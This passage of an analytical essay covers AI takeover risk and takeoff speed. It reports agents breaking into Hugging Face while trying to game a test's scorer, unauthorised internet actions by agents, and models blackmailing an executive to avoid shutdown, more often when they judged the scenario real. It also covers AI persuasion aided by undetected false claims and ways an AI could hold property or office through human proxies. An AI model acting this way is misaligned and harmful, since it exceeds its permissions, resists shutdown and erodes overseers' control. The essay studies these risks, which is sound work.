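An AI can also take resources it can't buy. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and reported that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack after exchanging messages, which the test was supposed to prevent.

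The agents showed that they could cooperate on a large scale and get into a real company's systems, which would be very useful abilities for an AI that wanted money or computers. But METR judged that the attack was mainly an attempt to understand how the test's scoring program worked, so the agents' goal was apparently limited to the test.

That is only partly reassuring, because Hugging Face still suffered a real break-in, whatever the reason. And an AI with a narrow goal can still find it easiest to use somebody else's property, as in Omohundro's example of a chess-playing robot.

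In 2026 the AI Security Institute examined 122 runs and found 19 actions on the internet that the AIs had no permission to take. All 19 came from 10 runs, so about 92 per cent of the runs had none. But even a low rate could matter if companies ran millions of agents.

### Talking people round

The strongest results concern persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with nearly 7,000 people and 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again. The AIs included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini. A control group instead chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

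To find good human opponents for the AIs, the researchers held a tournament with 1,154 contestants and kept roughly the best tenth. They also recruited debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions, and let them choose the topics. The best performers could win £1,000. The AIs moved opinion by about 13 or 14 points more than the control conversation did.

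| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 of the best tournament contestants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching took about eight hours. Debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. They made more factual claims afterwards, but their gain in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance. When the researchers estimated each human persuader's effect separately, none was larger than the AI's.

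The AI seems to have won mostly by writing more. Its average reply was 294 words long and began in under a second, while an elite debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of claims strongly predicted how far people changed their minds.

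The inaccurate claims were about as closely linked to persuasion as the accurate ones, and people were almost completely unable to tell when their partner was making things up. This would help a dishonest AI. But if speed and volume are its main advantage, it might lose much of its lead in a spoken conversation, where it has to talk at a pace people can follow.

In the fourth experiment, which used real money, people received a £1 bonus, talked to either Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional canvasser, and then decided how much of the bonus to give to Save the Children. The 18 canvassers came from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for that charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised an extra 6.6 pence per person and the AI raised an extra 21.3 pence.

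This is impressive, but participants could lose at most a pound, which they had only just received. Persuading someone to hand over their savings or access to a data centre would probably be harder. The researchers also note that participants had agreed to take part in a study. In ordinary life, people can end the conversation, and an AI might struggle to reach them at all.

Most of the effect faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked people about the policies again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

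How much this limits an AI depends on whom it needs to influence. To win a referendum, it would have to reach millions of voters shortly before they voted. But an AI that briefed the same minister every morning could renew its effect daily, and a slow takeoff would give it plenty of time to do so. The experiments don't test that kind of relationship, but they give some reason to worry about it.

### Making threats

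Some AIs have tried blackmail in tests. In Anthropic's 2025 experiments, *Agentic Misalignment*, 16 models from several developers handled email at fictional companies. In one scenario, the emails showed that an executive planned to shut the model down that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96 per cent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80 per cent.

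Anthropic designed the scenario to leave the model few alternatives to blackmail, and put evidence of the affair where the model was sure to find it. Models may also have noticed that the story was suspiciously neat. When Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was being tested, the model blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, but in only 6.5 per cent of those where it concluded that it was a test. This suggests that people can't dismiss the behaviour as play-acting, though what a model writes about its beliefs isn't always reliable.

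Francesca Gomez repeated the blackmail scenario later that year with ten models and more than 66,000 runs. On average, the models used blackmail in about 39 per cent of runs. When they could report their concerns through a channel that guaranteed a pause and an independent review, the rate fell to about 1 per cent. The models evidently used blackmail mainly when they lacked a better option. A working complaints system might also have improved behaviour in the vending-machine tests, although nobody seems to have tried one there.

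TechRepublic cites the Manager Coercion Benchmark, which tests how AIs behave when they manage other AIs. Explicitly telling them not to coerce anyone also reduced the worst behaviour in every model. Anthropic has since published research on how it made its models less likely to behave as they did in the blackmail tests.

These experiments show that several AIs could find compromising information and use it, and that many did so under pressure. They don't show that an AI could build lasting power this way. The executive might call the police or confess to his wife. An AI that still needed people to run its computers would take a considerable risk by threatening one of them.

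### Authority without ownership

People have already given AIs some authority without being threatened. Luna dismissed one of its shop assistants in August 2026 for lateness and other misconduct. In September, Andon Labs announced Pion, a platform that lets people hand a business over to AI agents with access to email, telephones and banking. Pion is a trial version with a waiting list, and Luna's accounts give little reason for confidence in it, but the company says it aims to automate every part of an organisation.

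Governments have been more cautious, with one exception. In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as his minister for public procurement. But the decree made Rama responsible for Diella, so its position depends entirely on his.

Political campaigns reportedly use AI to hold text conversations with voters, and hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the companies that build the most persuasive systems could gain great influence, since they can decide which positions their AIs argue for. A misaligned AI at one of those companies might then need to influence only its own developer to gain that influence for itself.

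The law makes it hard for an AI to keep any of this for itself. No major legal system treats an AI as a person, so it can't own a bank account, sign a lease or sue a customer who doesn't pay. Andon Labs holds the lease on Luna's shop and legally employs everyone who works there. When Luna cancels a shift, people at the company handle the pay. If the founders ended the experiment, they could take back the credit card, and Luna would have no claim to what was left of the $100,000.

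Some AIs get a little money to spend. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold things on behalf of the company's staff. One agent offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls as a present for itself, because its human had said it could buy one thing for less than $5. Its permission to spend the money was much weaker than a right to keep it.

A few American states have passed laws against recognising AIs as legal persons, including Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024. Anyone who wanted to give AIs economic rights would have to overcome such laws, and probably a good deal of public resistance.

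An AI might get round the problem by using a company. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that in parts of the United States, somebody could set up a company, bind it to follow a program's decisions, and then withdraw, leaving it with no human members. The program would control the company's property without owning anything itself. Several states would dissolve a company that had no members for 90 days, and a court might refuse to accept the arrangement. An AI could avoid these difficulties by finding one person willing to remain the owner and do what it suggested.

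Political office has similar barriers. The US Constitution, for example, requires members of the House of Representatives to be at least 25 years old and to have been citizens for seven years. An AI could get round such rules in a similar way, through a person who holds the office and follows its decisions. In 2024 Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, and promised to let a chatbot make all his decisions. Wyoming's secretary of state objected that only a real person could hold office, but the candidate was Miller himself, and his name stayed on the ballot, though he lost heavily. If he had won, he would have been the legal mayor, and the chatbot would have made his decisions for as long as he kept his promise.

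## How fast is takeoff likely to be?

AI systems are increasingly useful to the people who build AI. This affects the speed of takeoff, because a better AI can help its developers make the next one sooner. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) recounts how the mathematician I. J. Good, in 1965, imagined a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. He thought it would design even better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

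Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, dispute the word "unquestionably" because each improvement might be harder to find than the last, or research might run short of something AI can't supply. They work out how strong the feedback would have to be to overcome these problems.

### When does progress sustain itself?

Their model tracks *algorithmic efficiency*, which is higher when developers need less computing power to train an AI of a given ability. By 2026, the time needed to train an AI as good as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had fallen by a factor of about 700.

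Greater efficiency affects later progress in two ways. Past discoveries can make new ones easier or harder to find. Greater efficiency also makes AIs more capable, and more capable AIs can find improvements faster. Let E be the percentage by which the flow of new improvements grows when efficiency rises by 1 per cent, while the number of human researchers and chips stays the same. Then

E = direct effect + (effect of efficiency on ability × effect of ability on research)

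Without any more people or chips, progress keeps accelerating if E is more than 1 and fades if E is less than 1. The threshold is 1 because a system that is 1 per cent more efficient needs improvements that are 1 per cent larger just to keep growing at the same percentage rate.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the direct effect is 0.3, a 1 per cent gain in efficiency raises AI ability by 2 per cent, and each 1 per cent gain in ability speeds up research by 0.6 per cent. Then E = 0.3 + 2 × 0.6 = 1.5. Now suppose researchers have too few chips for their experiments, so more capable AIs spend most of their time waiting for results. If the 0.6 falls to 0.1, E is only 0.5.

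Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1 − E) times as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months, the next four look like this:

| Doubling | Fading (E = 0.5) | Steady (E = 1) | Accelerating (E = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 17 | 12 | 8.5 |
| Third | 24 | 12 | 6 |
| Fourth | 34 | 12 | 4.2 |
| Fifth | 48 | 12 | 3 |

Five doublings, which make training 32 times as efficient, take more than 11 years in the fading case and less than 3 years in the accelerating one. In the accelerating case, the formula implies infinitely many doublings within 41 months. That can't happen, so something would have to reduce E before then.

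### What could break the loop?

A shortage of chips is only one thing that could slow progress. AIs might be good at carrying out research but bad at choosing what to study, so progress would still depend on a few human experts. Developers might also run out of good data. Some improvements might work only in very large training runs, so they would be of little use without more hardware. Forethought estimated in 2025 that the largest training runs could grow roughly another 10,000-fold before electricity and other limits stopped that growth.

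AI might also speed up only part of the work. Suppose training involves two jobs that each use half the computing power, and AI cuts the computing power needed for one of them by a factor of 100. The total falls by about half, from 100 units to 50.5. Efficiency then hardly improves until somebody speeds up the other job. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, and while it lasted it could look like the start of a takeoff.

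They also distinguish between narrow and broad ability. AI research relies on skills such as programming, where a computer can quickly check the answer. An AI could therefore get better at improving AI without improving as much at running a mine or persuading a parliament.

Better AIs earn more, and their developers can spend the income on more chips and data. This could keep progress accelerating even if better algorithms alone would not. Cunningham and colleagues expect this process to be slower than improving algorithms, since somebody has to build the hardware.

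### How quickly is AI improving?

METR's best-known measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task that an AI completes half the time. METR judges length by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and have grown about tenfold a year since. The post predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027. Its reasoning was that developers had been rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and couldn't keep doing so once it took up a large share of their computing power.

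It is hard to tell whether that has happened, because the best models have passed the limit of what the test can reliably measure. In May 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and said that its current tasks couldn't reliably measure anything longer. The tasks are also mostly about software. An AI that finishes a long programming task half the time may still be far from reliable enough to run a company.

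The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one score. The best score has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024, with no obvious recent change in speed. If AI were already making AI research much faster, we might expect that rise to be speeding up.

Cunningham and colleagues use the same index to estimate whether the loop can sustain itself. Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so they assume that 15 per cent more effort raises efficiency by about 15 per cent. They estimate that this efficiency gain is worth about one point on the index. The loop therefore sustains itself if each extra point makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive.

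They don't think it does yet. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them about four times as productive. Even if that were true, their productivity would have risen by only about 9 per cent with each point. For it to rise by 15 per cent with each point, they would have had to become about nine times as productive.

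Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this calculation is rough. They had almost no direct evidence about how much a more capable AI adds to research, and they expect the effect to grow. The gain from the last few points could be much larger than the average over all 16.

### What has changed inside the companies?

In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to classify it. It also reported that month that it had found no sustained doubling of progress due to AI.

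These statements are compatible. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would take 74 per cent as long, making it only 1.35 times as fast. AI can also speed up work that people lead, so the true figure could be higher.

Two months later, stronger evidence of acceleration appeared. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a small METR team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main result, that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's own version of Epoch's index (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

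METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of it to AI. If we apply that share to the extra 0.9, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is short of a doubling. The new estimate therefore doesn't clearly contradict Anthropic's September finding, but it makes that finding less reassuring.

The acceleration is easier to see in models that Anthropic hasn't released, three of which it finished training between July and October. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that anyone looking only at public models could still argue that the rate of progress hasn't changed. This may partly explain why Epoch's line looks so steady.

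However, the estimate is fragile. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

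Salvaggio adds that METR has close ties to the industry, and that its report appeared shortly before Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public. Investors might like to hear that a company's product is improving itself, so this is a fair reason for caution. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that publishing the details could help other developers go faster. He may be right, but outsiders still can't check the result.

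Anthropic's staff reported a much larger effect than METR measured. In informal polls and interviews, people using the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice the figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. At 15 per cent a point, productivity doubles every five points, so these answers would put the loop above Cunningham and colleagues' threshold if the new model was less than five points ahead of Mythos 5.

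There are good reasons not to take the answers literally. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, it objected to the company's use of a staff survey, partly because the sample was small and people find such questions hard to answer accurately. And if researchers were 12 times as productive while progress was only about twice as fast, something else must have been holding progress back, and computing power is an obvious candidate. METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of them.

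OpenAI's figures also show rapid but uneven improvement. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) describes a report OpenAI published in November. Between March and October, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI warned that some of the increase may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegated.

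The agents could monitor training runs by themselves 79 per cent of the time, but succeeded at only 25 per cent of tasks that involved writing code for running finished models. Most of the important ideas still came from people. The researchers on the first stage of GPT-6 Astra's training credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. One said that his main idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

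Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI classed GPT-6.2 Astra as its first publicly released model to reach the "High" level for AI self-improvement. That rating describes what the model can do and doesn't show that progress is accelerating by itself. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen 2026), a survey of published research, found that some systems can improve the way they make later improvements, but only in limited settings, and found no proof yet of reliably accelerating self-improvement.

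### Dates are not speeds

Many forecasts are about when AI will reach some level of ability, not how fast takeoff will be. Someone could expect human-level AI in 2050 and superintelligence a week later, while someone else could expect human-level AI in 2028 followed by twenty years of gradual improvement.

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, forecasts when a company will have an "automated coder". It counts a company as having one once the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

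One reason was that time horizons seemed to be doubling about every four months, rather than every five and a half as they had previously estimated. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one. If time horizons double every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

The Forecasting Research Institute's surveys of experts and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) give much later dates. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, assuming it arrives before 2100.

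But the Institute's definition is harder to meet, because it requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. An automated coder could exist for years without meeting it. The gap of about twenty years therefore overstates the disagreement, although some of the disagreement is probably real. The Institute itself says recent test results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

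Definitions can matter even more than this. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of human labour. The first date was 13 years earlier than in a survey from the previous year. Rewording the same question can shift the answer by ten to fifteen years.

Fewer forecasts deal directly with speed. In a 2025 pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, METR asked experts and superforecasters whether "effective compute", which combines the amount of computing power with how efficiently developers use it, would start growing three times as fast by 2029. Cunningham and colleagues report that the median expert gave this a 20 per cent chance and the median superforecaster 8 per cent. Anthropic's 1.9-fold acceleration would be almost halfway to a threefold one,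 if its index measures the same thing.

These forecasters may have been too cautious. Even Ryan Greenblatt, who expects AI to overtake top experts by about 2032, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. By contrast, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance in May 2026 that an AI would be able to build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. Clark was forecasting only that an AI could do this, and the successor might be only slightly better than the AI that built it.

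In the *AI 2027* scenario, superintelligence arrives about nine months after AI matches the best programmers. In April 2026 Kokotajlo judged that real events were moving roughly 65 per cent as fast as the scenario. At that pace, the nine months would become about fourteen. However, his comparison covers the years before AI takes over programming, and the later pace might be quite different. By November, Mowshowitz thought that the acceleration of AI research was several months ahead of the scenario, but this is only one of its many predictions.

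### Probably months or years

The evidence favours what Bostrom calls a moderate takeoff, lasting months to years, and is strongest against a fast takeoff of minutes to days. Anthropic seems to finish a major training run every month or two. If each large improvement needs a new run, several generations of AI would take many months. An AI could avoid this limit by finding a way to make itself far more intelligent without long training or new experiments. There is little sign of that so far, though nobody can test a future AI's best ideas in advance.

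A slow takeoff, lasting decades, is harder to rule out. Developers might reach human-level AI and then run short of chips, electricity or data. Cunningham and colleagues' figures suggest that the loop was still too weak to sustain itself at the start of the autumn. But developers are buying more chips every year, so AI can improve quickly even if E is below 1. Progress is already accelerating at one leading company, so a takeoff lasting decades would require a considerable slowdown.

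The evidence is much weaker on whether takeoff would last six months or six years. Takeoff begins when AI reaches human level, and nearly all the available figures describe the period before that. A feedback loop that is weak while people choose the ideas might become strong when AI chooses them too, or it might weaken as the easy discoveries run out. If the AI still needed human industry, the length of takeoff could determine whether it had time to gain political influence before it became superintelligent.

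### What would a pause change?

These estimates assume that developers keep going as fast as they can, but they can also pause. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after its agents probed US government websites. Less than two months later, the company released GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents as its new frontier model. A short pause at one company can evidently delay its work without changing the general trend.

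Even a longer pause might delay AI by less than the length of the pause. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3 times a year. Suppose every developer stopped training for a year but kept buying chips at that rate, then used them all in the next training run. By their estimates, the extra hardware would be worth almost 8 points on Epoch's index, or about half a year of normal progress. The one-year pause would then delay AI by only about six months, and the first model after it would be an unusually large jump. Limiting chip purchases as well would avoid this.

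The effect of a pause also depends on when it happens. A pause well before human-level AI mainly delays its arrival, while a pause during takeoff lengthens the takeoff. If progress is accelerating, the later pause gives people extra time when they have the least. In the accelerating case above, a six-month pause during the fourth doubling would extend that doubling from about four months to ten. But people would have to recognise what was happening quickly enough to stop, and by then an AI might be advising them against pausing.

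A company that stops alone also risks losing its lead. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down on 12 September, while METR was still finding that Anthropic had sped up. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, but Donald Trump and Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, opposed it. A joint pause would need a way to check what companies were doing with their unreleased models. METR's visit shows that outside researchers can get a good deal of access, at least when a company invites them.

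Local opposition could slow AI without any such agreement. It led to the cancellation of at least 20 US data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

If companies went on automating industry during a pause, the eventual superintelligence would depend less on people, as it would after a slow takeoff. If the pause also stopped the spread of robots, it might depend on people almost as much as it would have without the pause, but governments would have had longer to decide what an AI could own and who could switch it off.
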